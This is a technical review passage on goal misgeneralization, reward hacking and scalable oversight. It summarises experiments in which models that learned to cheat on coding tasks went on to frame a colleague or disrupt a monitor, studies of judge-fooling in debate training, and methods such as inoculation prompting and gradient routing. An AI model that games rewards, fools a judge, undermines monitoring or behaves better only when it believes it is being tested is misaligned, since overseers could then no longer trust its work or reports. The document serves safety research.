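A misspecified reward would be worse still. In the earlier example where unchecked finishes earn +1, an agent that correctly goes to the diamond gets a lower return than it would from a nearer, unobserved ghost. It therefore has positive regret in exactly the grids where it passes up such a ghost, and a method that selects high-regret grids would train it on them until it learned to go to the ghost instead.

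The timing of varied training may also matter. In Brown and Young's mazes, agents trained on targets with more distinct features later pursued more kinds of object. Those agents also kept some of their earlier preferences through a second stage of training, so if developers notice a wrong goal late and only then train on levels that correct it, part of that goal may remain. Mixing those levels in from the start avoids that risk, though Brown and Young did not compare the two approaches.

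### Does reward hacking spread?

Tests on language models are less clear-cut, because researchers cannot easily list the goals a model might have learned. They can instead check whether training on one kind of bad behaviour produces others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then sometimes praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

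In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking can have the same effect. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) describe the experiment and their attempt to repeat it in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Anthropic's researchers first taught models several ways to cheat on coding tasks, by describing them in the prompt or by training the models on documents about them. They then trained the models by reinforcement learning on tasks where the cheats worked. The models that learned to cheat also misbehaved on unrelated tests.

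The malign generalization score is the average rate of misbehaviour across these six tests. One measures whether the model will disrupt a system that monitors it, and another measures whether it will frame a colleague. The reward in the coding tasks caused the model to cheat, but nothing in those tasks rewarded disrupting monitoring or framing a colleague, so this wider misbehaviour came from how the model generalized.

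Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute used four openly available models, two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of GPT-OSS. In one version of the experiment, they described the cheats in the prompt and asked the model not to use them. All four models still learned to cheat under most training settings. In the other version, they did not mention cheating in the prompt, but first trained the models on about 70,000 invented articles, papers and blog posts that described it. Only the Olmo models learned to cheat in this version.

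The spread to other behaviour was much less consistent. The highest scores with the cheats in the prompt were between 4% and 6.4%. After training on the documents, the Olmo models that learned to cheat scored between 5.7% and 12.8%. One test accounted for most of these scores. The model with the highest score framed a colleague in 65% of trials, which contributed 10.8 of its 12.8 points because the score is an average of six tests.

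It is also hard to tell how much of the misbehaviour the cheating caused. For two of the four models, training on the documents raised the score before any reinforcement learning, which had not happened in Anthropic's experiments. A control version of the highest-scoring model, trained on tasks where the cheats did not work, also drifted slightly toward misalignment.

Golechha and colleagues also used a stricter grader than Anthropic's. The original graders had marked some confused or garbled answers from smaller models as misaligned, so the new one looked for clearly bad intent. This makes their positive results more believable, but their scores aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's.

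Other experiments suggest that cheating often stays narrow. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to cheat in certain contexts and sometimes found new cheats in unfamiliar tasks. The model did not become more broadly misaligned. It mostly carried over a tendency to seek success or reward when it could get them fairly easily.

The choice of model also seems to matter. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The researchers found it harder than expected to get models to cheat through reinforcement learning. They suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry a habit of cheating from one problem to the next, whereas GPT-OSS models carried it over much more readily in supervised experiments.

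Anthropic's finding looks real but not general. Models reliably learn the behaviour that a flawed reward reinforces. What else a model learns appears to depend on the model itself, on the text about cheating it has been given, and probably on details of training that nobody has yet identified.

### Permission changes the lesson

Inoculation prompting tells a model during training that cheating is allowed. This might prevent wider misbehaviour if that misbehaviour comes from what the model infers about itself when it cheats. Developers add to the training prompts an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, train the model on the same responses as before, and remove the instruction when they use the model.

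Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. Normally the model learns both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English and still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish but not in capitals.

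Their explanation is that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, which leaves training with less to change. The earlier example of a policy that chooses between left and right illustrates this. The gradient of the log-probability of left is one minus the probability of left. With no instruction, the probability is 0.5, so the gradient is also 0.5. If an instruction to go left has already raised the probability to 0.95, the gradient is only 0.05, and the same example changes the parameter a tenth as much.

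The effects of different wordings fit this explanation. An instruction that described the model's hidden habit of writing faulty code worked, while a similarly worded one that left out the fault did not. In another test, after researchers taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, "You are Bob" worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. The effect was weaker in a matching test with a character called Alice, who writes in capitals, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

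A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), tested the method on four kinds of flawed training data. In the coding experiment, every training example was a program written to pass one visible test case and fail on other inputs. With two of the four instructions tried, the trained model wrote correct programs more often than it had before training. Instructions on unrelated matters, such as avoiding a particular programming language, worked much worse.

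Two of their other tests are closer to strict goal misgeneralization, since the labels or verdicts in the training data were correct. For one, the researchers selected restaurant reviews so that those mentioning ambiance were always positive and the others never were. A model trained on these reviews learned to rely on mentions of ambiance and did badly when the researchers reversed the pattern. The best instruction, which told the model during training that reviews mentioning ambiance score higher, recovered most of the lost accuracy.

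In the other test, a user proposed an answer to a maths problem and the model praised and confirmed it. The user was right in every training example, so "confirm correct answers" and "confirm whatever the user proposes" fitted the training data equally well. Telling the model in training that the user was correct made it less likely to agree with wrong answers later. This worked with the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct", but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective.

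Tan and colleagues' work separates behaviour from motivation most clearly. They trained models on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When tested without the instruction, these models still wrote insecure code but were far less likely to misbehave in other ways than models trained on the same code without it. The instruction had changed the general tendency the models learned, but not the narrow behaviour. A developer who looked only at the code the models wrote could easily have missed the difference.

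The tendency may not have disappeared, since Tan and colleagues could bring it back fairly easily with other prompts. They suggest that an inoculated model may learn to show a trait only when some cue is present. They compare this with gradient routing, which confines a trait to part of the network rather than to a type of prompt.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that the cues can be surprisingly broad. They trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with ordinary data. When questions came in the format of those answers, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculating it with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" nearly eliminated this when there was no system prompt. But the rate rose to almost 100% when the system prompt was the inoculation prompt, and it was substantial even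 when the system prompt was "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Results varied a lot between training runs, and a different inoculation prompt left a much narrower trigger.

The problem may be smaller in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own responses. Dubiński and colleagues imitated this by training GPT-4.1 on false answers it had written itself under an inoculation prompt. With the prompt present, the model gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. Prompts that only resembled the inoculation prompt no longer had any effect. Training on self-written answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

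Evidence from reinforcement learning is mixed. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic found inoculation substantially reduced emergent misalignment and has used it to train its production models. Golechha and colleagues tried six versions of the prompt with the smaller Olmo model. The model learned to cheat under all of them, and on two of the main tests, misalignment was highest with inoculation prompts. This is only weak evidence against the method, because the experiment was small and there was little misalignment to prevent.

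Inoculation also requires developers to know what they want to prevent and to write a prompt that elicits it, which would be harder for a goal that nobody has thought of. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that elicited more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally worked better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, no instruction elicited the behaviour, but some still worked. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that inoculation prompts often failed to elicit harmful traits, possibly because the original model refused.

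### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Most of these experiments infer an agent's goal from its behaviour, but behaviour in a test, as in training, can be consistent with several goals. The CoinRun agent that ran past coins might have had the goal of moving right or of reaching the wall at the end of the level. To distinguish between these, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going, which suggests that its goal was to move right.

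The agent's value estimates suggested otherwise. Its training algorithm used a second output, called the critic, to predict future reward. The critic gave the highest value to being at the wall, and whether a coin was in view made no discernible difference. Two parts of one trained system had therefore learned different proxies, and only one of them was visible in the agent's choices. Researchers have since examined the internals of a network trained on the cheese maze, which offers evidence that behaviour can't provide.

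Langosco and colleagues also tried their formal test for goal-directed behaviour on paths they had generated by hand, with known goals, on a 20-by-20 grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the wrong square came from a goal-directed agent, and 0.07 for a mostly random path. But they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

Ordinary tests of language models may also miss the situations in which a bad tendency shows. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and helpful conversation. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to standard test questions were misaligned. When the system prompt asked for answers formatted like code, 25% were misaligned. Golechha and colleagues also found signs that one of their cheating models behaved better when its prompt suggested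 that it was being tested, though they tried this on only two models and are not confident in the effect.

The experiments also don't show how common goal misgeneralization is. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to produce it. The CoinRun researchers did the same by fixing the coin's position, which removed the variation that would have taught the intended goal.

The reward-hacking experiments are the hardest to interpret because their rewards favor cheating from the start. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) observes that developers can specify a goal badly and the system can then also generalize badly from it. A model that cheats on new coding tasks may simply have learned the behavior that was rewarded. If it then frames a colleague, it has also generalized badly, but removing the flaw in the reward might have prevented both. The experiment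 by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues on monitored compliance is a cleaner example of a language model learning the wrong goal from correct but incomplete rewards, although it depended on traits that the researchers had first given the model.

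## Proposals for supervising with few reliable labels

Researchers could fix goal misgeneralization in the maze experiments because they could score every level correctly. Developers of more capable systems often cannot score behavior this reliably, and scalable oversight research studies how to supervise those systems.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues posed the problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) using the example of a robot that cleans an office. Its developers care about how happy a user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody can do that after every training episode, so the reward has to come from a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible. A quick check misses things a thorough inspection would catch, like a mess hidden under the rug.

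Later papers usually address a harder problem. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) defines scalable oversight as reliable supervision of AI systems that may be more capable than whoever evaluates them. A correct label may not exist for work that is beyond the supervisor, whereas in the 2016 office example it exists but takes effort to get. Cloud and colleagues' gridworld has a few correct labels and many missing ones, so it is closer to the 2016 problem, and some researchers dispute that it models scalable oversight in the newer sense.

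The main proposals assume different things about labels:

| Proposal | Reliable labels it assumes | Reward when no person checks |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-supervised reinforcement learning | Rewards for a sample of episodes that resembles the rest | A learned reward, or the model's agreement with itself |
| Debate | None, but a judge who can verify particular claims | An AI judge's verdict after reading a critic's objections |
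| Recursive reward modelling | People's judgements, made with AI help | A reward model trained on those judgements |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | Enough to train a weak model | The weak model's labels |
| Easy-to-hard generalization | Labels for easy cases only | None |

### Learning the reward from a sample

In semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the agent sees its reward in only a small share of episodes, but developers judge it on all of them. The agent could ignore the unlabelled episodes, but it would then learn slowly. Amodei and colleagues suggested scoring those episodes with a reward model instead, giving less weight to uncertain predictions. They were most interested in letting the agent choose which episodes to have labelled.

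Finn, Yu and colleagues (2016), in *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, gave the problem a formal definition and a practical algorithm. An agent may practise in two sets of environments, L and U, which come from the same distribution p(M). It can observe the reward R only in L, but its policy should maximize expected reward over the whole distribution:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\,p(M)}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H} R(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

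Their algorithm, S3G, first trains a policy in L with the true reward and records its episodes there. In U, it alternates between adjusting a learned reward function, so that the recorded episodes score higher relative to those the agent currently produces, and training the agent on that learned reward. The recorded episodes replace the human demonstrations used in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour.

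Finn and colleagues compared S3G with reward regression, the plain reward model that Amodei and colleagues had described, on simulated robots. In one task, a cheetah-like robot could observe its reward when jumping a 0.2-metre wall but not a 0.5-metre one. The success rates below cover a range of conditions, including the unlabelled ones:

| Task | Trained only where reward is visible | Reward regression | S3G | True reward everywhere |
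|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering around an obstacle | 65% | 29% | 79% | 36% |
| Moving a two-joint arm | 75% | 60% | 98% | 80% |
| Jumping a wall | 56% | 73% | 79% | 86% |

Reward regression did worse than ignoring the unlabelled episodes in two of these tasks. In those two, S3G did better even than training on the true reward, probably because its learned reward gave better guidance along the way.

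The robots had the same goal in both sets of environments and only had to learn to achieve it under harder conditions. S3G would correct a wrong goal confined to unchecked episodes only if the learned reward carried over to those episodes. On the gridworld, all its recorded episodes would come from checked grids, so the learned reward would be ambiguous in the same way as that of any reward model whose input includes the flags.

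For language models, the missing label is often the right answer to a maths problem. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives a response a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. Without known answers, developers can sample several responses and reward those that agree with the majority. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain in *TraPO* that this often fails late in training because, when the majority answer is wrong, the update makes that answer more common and so strengthens its majority in the next round.

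Adding 3,000 unlabelled problems to 1,000 labelled ones raised accuracy by only 0.6% when the reward for the unlabelled problems came from the model's own confidence. TraPO therefore filters the unlabelled problems. It tracks how the share of correct responses to each labelled problem changes during training, and how the share of responses matching the majority answer changes for each unlabelled problem. It keeps only the unlabelled problems whose curves resemble those of the labelled ones. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way on 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled problems did better on every benchmark than one trained on 45,000 labelled problems.

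*GeoMin* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also surpassed full supervision with 10% of the labels, using a method that compares the model's internal features on correct and incorrect responses. *DE-Venus* (2026) reports the same result for the best method it tested on Qwen3-8B-Base. Most of the labels appear to be unnecessary, at least in mathematics.

But rewarding this kind of self-agreement could strengthen a wrong goal if the agent pursues it only in unlabelled episodes. Suppose the gridworld agent makes eight attempts at an unchecked grid, and five end at the ghost and three at the diamond. Majority voting gives the ghost attempts a reward of 1 and the diamond attempts 0. The average reward is 0.625, so the ghost attempts have an advantage of 0.375 and the diamond attempts −0.625. The update therefore makes the agent more likely to go to the ghost. TraPO's filter might not detect this,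 because it compares how agreement develops and not what the agent agrees on.

### Strengthening the judge

Another approach is to judge every episode and improve the judge. In debate, proposed in 2018, AI models argue against each other in front of a weaker judge, who only has to assess their arguments.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model this way on competition-style maths. The training has four steps:

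1. The model, acting as generator, writes a solution.
2. The same model, acting as critic, writes a short argument that the solution is wrong.
3. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and votes eight times on whether the answer is correct.
4. The generator's reward is the share of votes in its favour, r, and the critic's is 1 − r. Both sets of episodes update the same network.

The judge stayed fixed and had no access to the true answers. When Kenton and colleagues trained the generator without a critic, it quickly learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 60% of the way through training, almost all its solutions contained comments impersonating the judge or the critic.

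Peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% with training on the true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak. That may matter more, because developers without true labels cannot see when accuracy starts to fall and training should stop.

The result depended on a word limit for the critic. Without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to hacking the judge by default, and that limits of up to 150 words prevented this here but left less room to explain subtle errors. With a deliberately weakened judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the generator reply made the judge more accurate.

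For debate to improve a weak judge's labels, checking the critic's claims seems essential. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and that the judge must verify the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them.

Suppose a critic can see the whole gridworld and reports that the agent has stepped on a ghost. If the supervisor can't check, the critic gets the most reward by reporting a ghost every time, so its reports carry no information. If the supervisor can look at the square the critic points to, the critic gains nothing from a false report, and the agent loses its reward when a report is true. Debate can therefore correct a wrong goal in episodes that no person checks, if faults are hard to find but easy to confirm.

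Kenton and colleagues came closest to testing this when they told the generator to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak. But the judge scored every episode, and the bad motive came from a prompt, so the test doesn't show what would happen to a learned goal that appears only where the judge can't tell good work from bad.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) notes that work on scalable oversight generally assumes that people's true preferences follow a function that they find hard to compute but whose answers some procedure can certify. It argues that theory in this area should centre on learning, because even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the worst cases of very hard problems.

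Task decomposition helps the judge by giving it smaller questions. Iterated amplification, for example, builds the training signal for a hard question from answers to easier ones. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) proposed a version called recursive reward modelling. Developers first train an agent A₁ on a task that people can judge unaided. A₁ then helps people judge the work of A₂, A₂ helps them judge A₃, and so on. At each step, people's judgements train a reward model, which scores the new agent.

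For instance, if A₃ redesigns a large program, A₂ might help judge the redesign by tracing how one change affects the rest of the code. This approach requires that judging work is easier than doing it, and that each helper's task is simpler and narrower than the task it helps to judge.

Recursive reward modelling would correct a wrong goal in A₃ if A₂'s help exposed A₃'s bad work and the reward model generalized from that. But if A₂ learned to help honestly only when people could check its help, its errors would distort A₃'s reward in the cases where people most depend on A₂'s help.

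Decomposition can also follow the structure of the agent. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a top-level agent sets subtasks and lower-level agents carry them out. Yan and Lipton (2024), in *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, studied the case where people can judge only outputs below a certain size. They found an algorithm that learns from scores on the small pieces, and its average losses shrink towards zero. When people can only rank outputs, learning also requires comparisons of high-level choices.

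Process reward models apply the same idea to reasoning by scoring each step of a solution. They work well in mathematics, where people or programs can often check a step on its own. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that open-ended work by AI agents often lacks labels for individual steps, and concludes that it is too early to rank process reward models, debate and recursive reward modelling for agents in real use.

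### Learning from a weaker teacher

Weak-to-strong generalization trains a model on a weak judge's labels and relies on the model to become more accurate than those labels. Developers train a small "teacher" model on correct labels, use it to label new examples, and train a larger "student" model on the teacher's labels, some of which are wrong. The student may already have learned the relevant concept in pretraining, and training may then bring out that concept more easily than it teaches the student to copy the teacher's mistakes.

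Researchers measure success as the performance gap recovered. A score of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it matches a student trained on correct labels. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion to predict which of two chat responses people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. A team of nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

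The methods the agents found were less general than this suggests. The researchers tried two of them on maths and coding problems. One worked on both, but the other failed on code. They also tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, where it added only half a point, within the noise. They had used only one simple way of asking for the larger model's own preferences, and they suspect it did not draw them out well enough.

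Success also depends on whether the labelled examples resemble the unlabelled ones. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, analysed data with a majority group, in which an irrelevant feature goes along with the right answer, and a minority group, in which it doesn't. Most photographs of cows show pasture, for example, but a few show desert. Let η_ℓ be the minority's share of the teacher's labelled data, η_u its share of the data the teacher labels for the student, and η_t its share at test time. In the simplest case, where the two models represent the irrelevant feature in unrelated ways, the correlation adds the following to each model's error, up to a common factor:

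$$\text{teacher: } (\eta_t-\eta_\ell)^2 R \qquad\qquad \text{student: } (\eta_u-\eta_\ell)^2 R$$

R measures how far apart the two groups are in the teacher's representation. If the minority makes up 40% of the labelled data, 10% of the unlabelled data and half of the test data, the teacher's extra error is 0.01R and the student's is 0.09R. If R is large enough, the student does worse than its teacher no matter how many examples the teacher labels. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in four image datasets, where the student's advantage generally shrank as the minority's shares of the labelled and unlabelled data moved apart.

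Selective checking creates this kind of difference because it makes long tasks rare in the labelled data. Weak-to-strong training gives unchecked episodes a training signal, and the student may generalize past scattered mistakes in it. But a wrong goal confined to those episodes will survive if the teacher's labels favor it there, as the gridworld's default reward does.

### Good labels on easy cases

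Easy-to-hard generalization avoids bad labels by training a model on cases developers can judge well, then using it on cases they can't. The model gets no correction on the hard cases, so the approach depends on the inductive bias of training.

Evidence is mixed on how well skills learned from easy data carry over to hard tasks. According to *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), Hase and colleagues found in 2024 that training on easy data did almost as well on hard tests as training on hard data. Pikus and colleagues found in 2025 that training on the hardest examples gave the largest gains and training on easy ones gave very little.

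Even when a skill carries over, training may pick out the wrong concept. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* using probes, small classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input. They trained one kind of probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to identify which of two solutions to a maths word problem was correct. In some tests they added a distracting feature to one of the solutions at random, such as a character in the prompt agreeing with it. The most noticeable distractions reduced accuracy.

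Another test used public statements labeled for both truth and political leaning. Most methods, including some trained without any labels, picked up political leaning even when the prompt was about truth. No method was reliable on all the tests, and combining easy labels with unsupervised methods helped only partly.

The researchers could see the failures in these tests because they had correct labels for the hard cases, which they would not have in real use. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that results on an easier task show only how a model behaves in that setting. If a model pursues a wrong goal only on hard tasks, training and testing on easy ones won't penalize or reveal it.

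### Leaving the reward alone

All these proposals depend on the reward. They aim to make it more accurate, extend it to more episodes, or rely on what the policy learns from it to generalize. The policy can still learn something unwanted from any remaining errors, and each new judge or reward model may have flaws of its own that the policy can exploit.

Localization is meant to address the errors that remain. It does not change the reward, so the agent may keep visiting unchecked ghosts until training ends. Developers then remove the part of the network that learned from the ghosts they caught. This works only if that part also contains the tendency to visit unchecked ghosts.

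Scalable oversight can be combined with localization by supplying the labels that localization needs. For example, when a debate judge flags bad work in an episode, the flag could determine which part of the network is updated instead of lowering the reward. The judge would still have to recognize enough bad work for the unwanted tendency to concentrate in the intended part of the network.

Ward and colleagues suggest that developers with several monitors use some to lower the reward and others to direct where learning happens. With only one monitor, developers can use it mainly for localization and apply a penalty in a smaller share of training. The policy often learns the main task better from penalties, but it may exploit a monitor that affects its reward, so the choice depends on how likely that is.

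Ward and colleagues also propose a form of easy-to-hard training. Developers would verify that some easy environments offer no way to cheat, then train the network on them with the removable part switched off. The part they intend to keep would then train directly under a correct reward, while harder environments with flawed rewards would train both parts. Their reinforcement learning experiments used simple programmed monitors, and they caution that a language model acting as judge may interact differently with this kind of training.

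## How gradient routing places learning in chosen parts of a network

Gradient routing changes which parameters learn from which data by altering only the backward pass of training. A network processes its input in a forward pass, in which each unit computes a number, its activation, from the activations of earlier units. The training program then calculates a loss, a number that training tries to lower. In REINFORCE, the loss is minus the sum of each return times the log-probability of the action taken, so lowering it gives the update rule described earlier. In the backward pass, or backpropagation, the program works back from the loss to find the gradient for each parameter.

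### Masking the backward pass

Cloud and colleagues treat the network as a graph. Each node v is one step of the calculation, and an edge runs from v to every node u that uses its output. Ordinary backpropagation finds the effect of v on the loss L by adding up its effects through all those u. Gradient routing multiplies each of these effects by a weight α, which developers can choose separately for each edge and each data point i:

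$$\delta_v^{\,i} = \sum_{u} \alpha_{vu}^{\,i} \, \delta_u^{\,i} \, \frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

Here δ is the routed derivative of the loss with respect to the node in its subscript, and the sum covers every node u that uses v's output. The calculation starts at the loss, whose derivative with respect to itself is 1, and moves backwards. If every weight is 1, the result is ordinary backpropagation. A weight of 0 blocks the training signal along an edge, a weight between 0 and 1 weakens it, and a negative weight reverses it.

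In practice, developers don't need to choose a weight for every edge. Cloud and colleagues put masks on the outputs of a few layers and usually gave all data with the same label the same mask. In PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks, this takes one line per layer:

```
x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()
```

The variable `act` holds the layer's activations, and `mask` has one entry for each of them. The function `detach()` returns the same numbers but makes the library treat them as constants in the backward pass. The two terms always add up to `act`, so the next layer receives the same input as it would without a mask. The mask multiplies only the gradient passing back through the layer. The extra computation is negligible compared with the network's matrix multiplications.

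Masks can also take values other than 0 and 1. To remove knowledge of trees and forests from a small language model trained on children's stories, Cloud and colleagues added 64 removable neurons to each of five layers. The mask value for the original neurons in those layers depended on the word. It was −0.75 for "tree", which appeared only in the stories they wanted the model to forget, and the normal 1 for "the", which is common in all stories. "Bird" was about four times as common in the stories to be forgotten as in the others, and had a value in between.

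With a negative weight, the original neurons learn to predict a word worse while the new ones learn to predict it better. Cloud and colleagues suspect that this makes the two groups work against each other. The loss is the same as before, but part of the network is no longer trained to lower it. Masks of 0 and 1 avoid this problem, and the gridworld experiment used only those.

### One update, with and without a mask

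Suppose a network has an input of 1 and two hidden units, A and B. Each unit multiplies the input by an incoming weight of 0.5. The output is the sum of the two activations, each multiplied by an outgoing weight of 1, so it equals 1. The target is 2, and the loss is half the squared error, or 0.5. The developers plan to delete unit A after training and want this example to train only that unit, so the mask is 1 for A and 0 for B.

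The gradient for an incoming weight is the error times the outgoing weight times the input, or −1 × 1 × 1 = −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, an ordinary update raises both incoming weights to 0.6. The mask makes B's gradient zero, so B's incoming weight stays at 0.5.

The gradient for an outgoing weight is the error times the unit's activation, or −1 × 0.5 = −0.5, so the update raises the weight to 1.05. B's outgoing weight rises too, because the mask acts on the signal passing back through B's activation, and the outgoing weight comes after that point. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, prevent such updates by computing all gradients normally and then setting those of the protected parameters to zero.

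| | Before the update | No mask | Mask on activations | Mask on parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's incoming weight | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B's incoming weight | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A's outgoing weight | 1 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| B's outgoing weight | 1 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1 |
| Output | 1 | 1.26 | 1.155 | 1.13 |
| Output with A deleted | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.525 | 0.5 |

The output before the update is 1 and the loss is 0.5 no matter which mask the developers choose. With the mask on parameters, deleting A afterwards leaves the network exactly as it would have been without this example.

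Cloud and colleagues note that any gradient-based optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, can use the masked gradients. But Ward and colleagues point out a problem with Adam, a widely used optimizer that divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of how large its gradients usually are. If masking halves all of a parameter's gradients, the estimate also halves, so the update stays the same size. In Ward and colleagues' version of gradient routing, a flagged episode counts double for the removable part of the network and not at all for the part they keep, so Adam would cancel some of the intended effect. They avoid this by computing the estimate from the unmasked gradients.

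### Why not use the labels as a penalty or a filter?

When oversight is partial and the agent can tell where it applies, lowering the reward for episodes that developers know ended at a ghost teaches the agent to avoid only the ghosts under oversight.

In a 2025 research agenda, two of the method's inventors compared this choice to that of a teacher who can catch only some cheating and must decide whether to act on it during the midterms or wait until the final exam. Acting early does more to shape behaviour. But if students gain from cheating slightly more and can make it slightly harder to detect, acting early pushes them towards cheating that the teacher can't detect. Gradient routing corresponds to waiting, because the detected cases don't affect the reward and developers intervene only at the end.

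Filtering means leaving the labelled bad examples out of training. This works well if the labels cover nearly all the bad examples. Suppose 1,000 stories contain something a network should not learn and developers have labelled 200 of them. After filtering, the whole network still learns from the other 800.

Gradient routing keeps the 200 labelled stories and trains the removable part on them. The 800 unlabelled stories still update the whole network, as they would after filtering. So if gradient routing does better than filtering, training on the 200 must change which parts of the network learn from the 800.

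### The absorption hypothesis

Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption and explain it in three steps:

1. Routing a limited set of data to one region creates features there that are useful for a broader task.
2. Those features help with related data that developers did not route, so the network makes smaller errors on that data.
3. Because the errors are smaller, the network has less reason to learn the same features elsewhere.

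The two-unit network can illustrate this if the outgoing weights stay fixed at 1. Suppose labelled examples have already taught A to contribute 1.8 towards the target of 2, while B contributes 0. Unlabelled examples of the same kind then train both units. The output starts only 0.2 short of the target, and both units receive the same update each time, so training ends with A at 1.9 and B at 0.1. When the developers delete A, the output falls to 0.1.

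Without the labelled examples, both units would start at 0 and end at 1, so deleting A would leave half of what the network had learned. If A had learned from the labelled examples but was switched off for unlabelled ones, the error would be the full 2, and B would learn to produce the whole output, which would remain after A was deleted. Absorption therefore needs both parts to be active in the forward pass, even when only one is supposed to learn.

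Cloud and colleagues add that absorption may strengthen the features that cause it. This can happen in the two-unit network if the outgoing weights are trained too. Suppose both of A's weights are 1.3 and both of B's are 0.1. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the same unit's other weight, so each of A's weights moves 13 times as far as the corresponding weight in B.

The two calculations show different mechanisms. In the first, A makes the whole update smaller, and in the second, A takes a larger share of it. Ward and colleagues call the first inoculation, as in inoculation prompting, and reserve "absorption" for the second. Either would protect B. But if only the first operates, developers might get the same result more simply, for example with a prompt, whereas the second depends on where the features are in the network.

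In reinforcement learning, a smaller error means that the removable part has already made the rewarded action likely, for instance a step towards an unobserved ghost. Taking an action that is already likely changes the policy little, as with inoculation prompting. The agent also expects the reward by then, so the advantage is small. The rest of the network therefore learns little from the episode.

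However, absorption requires features in the removable part to respond to unlabelled cases as well as labelled ones. Suppose A learns "go to ghosts under oversight" instead of "go to ghosts". A then contributes nothing when a ghost is not under oversight, and A and B learn equally about those ghosts. Absorption therefore depends on how the removable part generalizes, as other remedies depend on how a reward model or the policy itself generalizes. With absorption, though, developers benefit if the unwanted tendency generalizes broadly from the cases they caught. Evidence that absorption happens is mixed. Shilov and colleagues found signs of it in the size of gradients, while Ward and colleagues call their own evidence weak.

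### Experts that never run together

DEMix layers, a 2021 design for language models, also use labels to divide learning between parts of a network. Each layer contains several small networks called experts, one for each kind of text, and only the expert for the current text runs. Developers can remove a kind of knowledge by deleting its expert.

Cloud and colleagues tested training separate experts on separate data as an alternative to gradient routing on the children's stories. In each layer, one expert trained on stories labelled for forgetting, and the other trained on everything else, including any such stories that had no label. Unless every such story was labelled, deleting the first expert made the model better at predicting the stories it was meant to forget. The second expert had learned from the unlabelled ones and from much more other text.

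This is the case in which A is switched off. The first expert does not run on an unlabelled story, so nothing it has learned can reduce the error on that story. Each expert also learns from less data and cannot build on the others' features. In a network with gradient routing, every part can use what the others have learned, although only some parts are updated.

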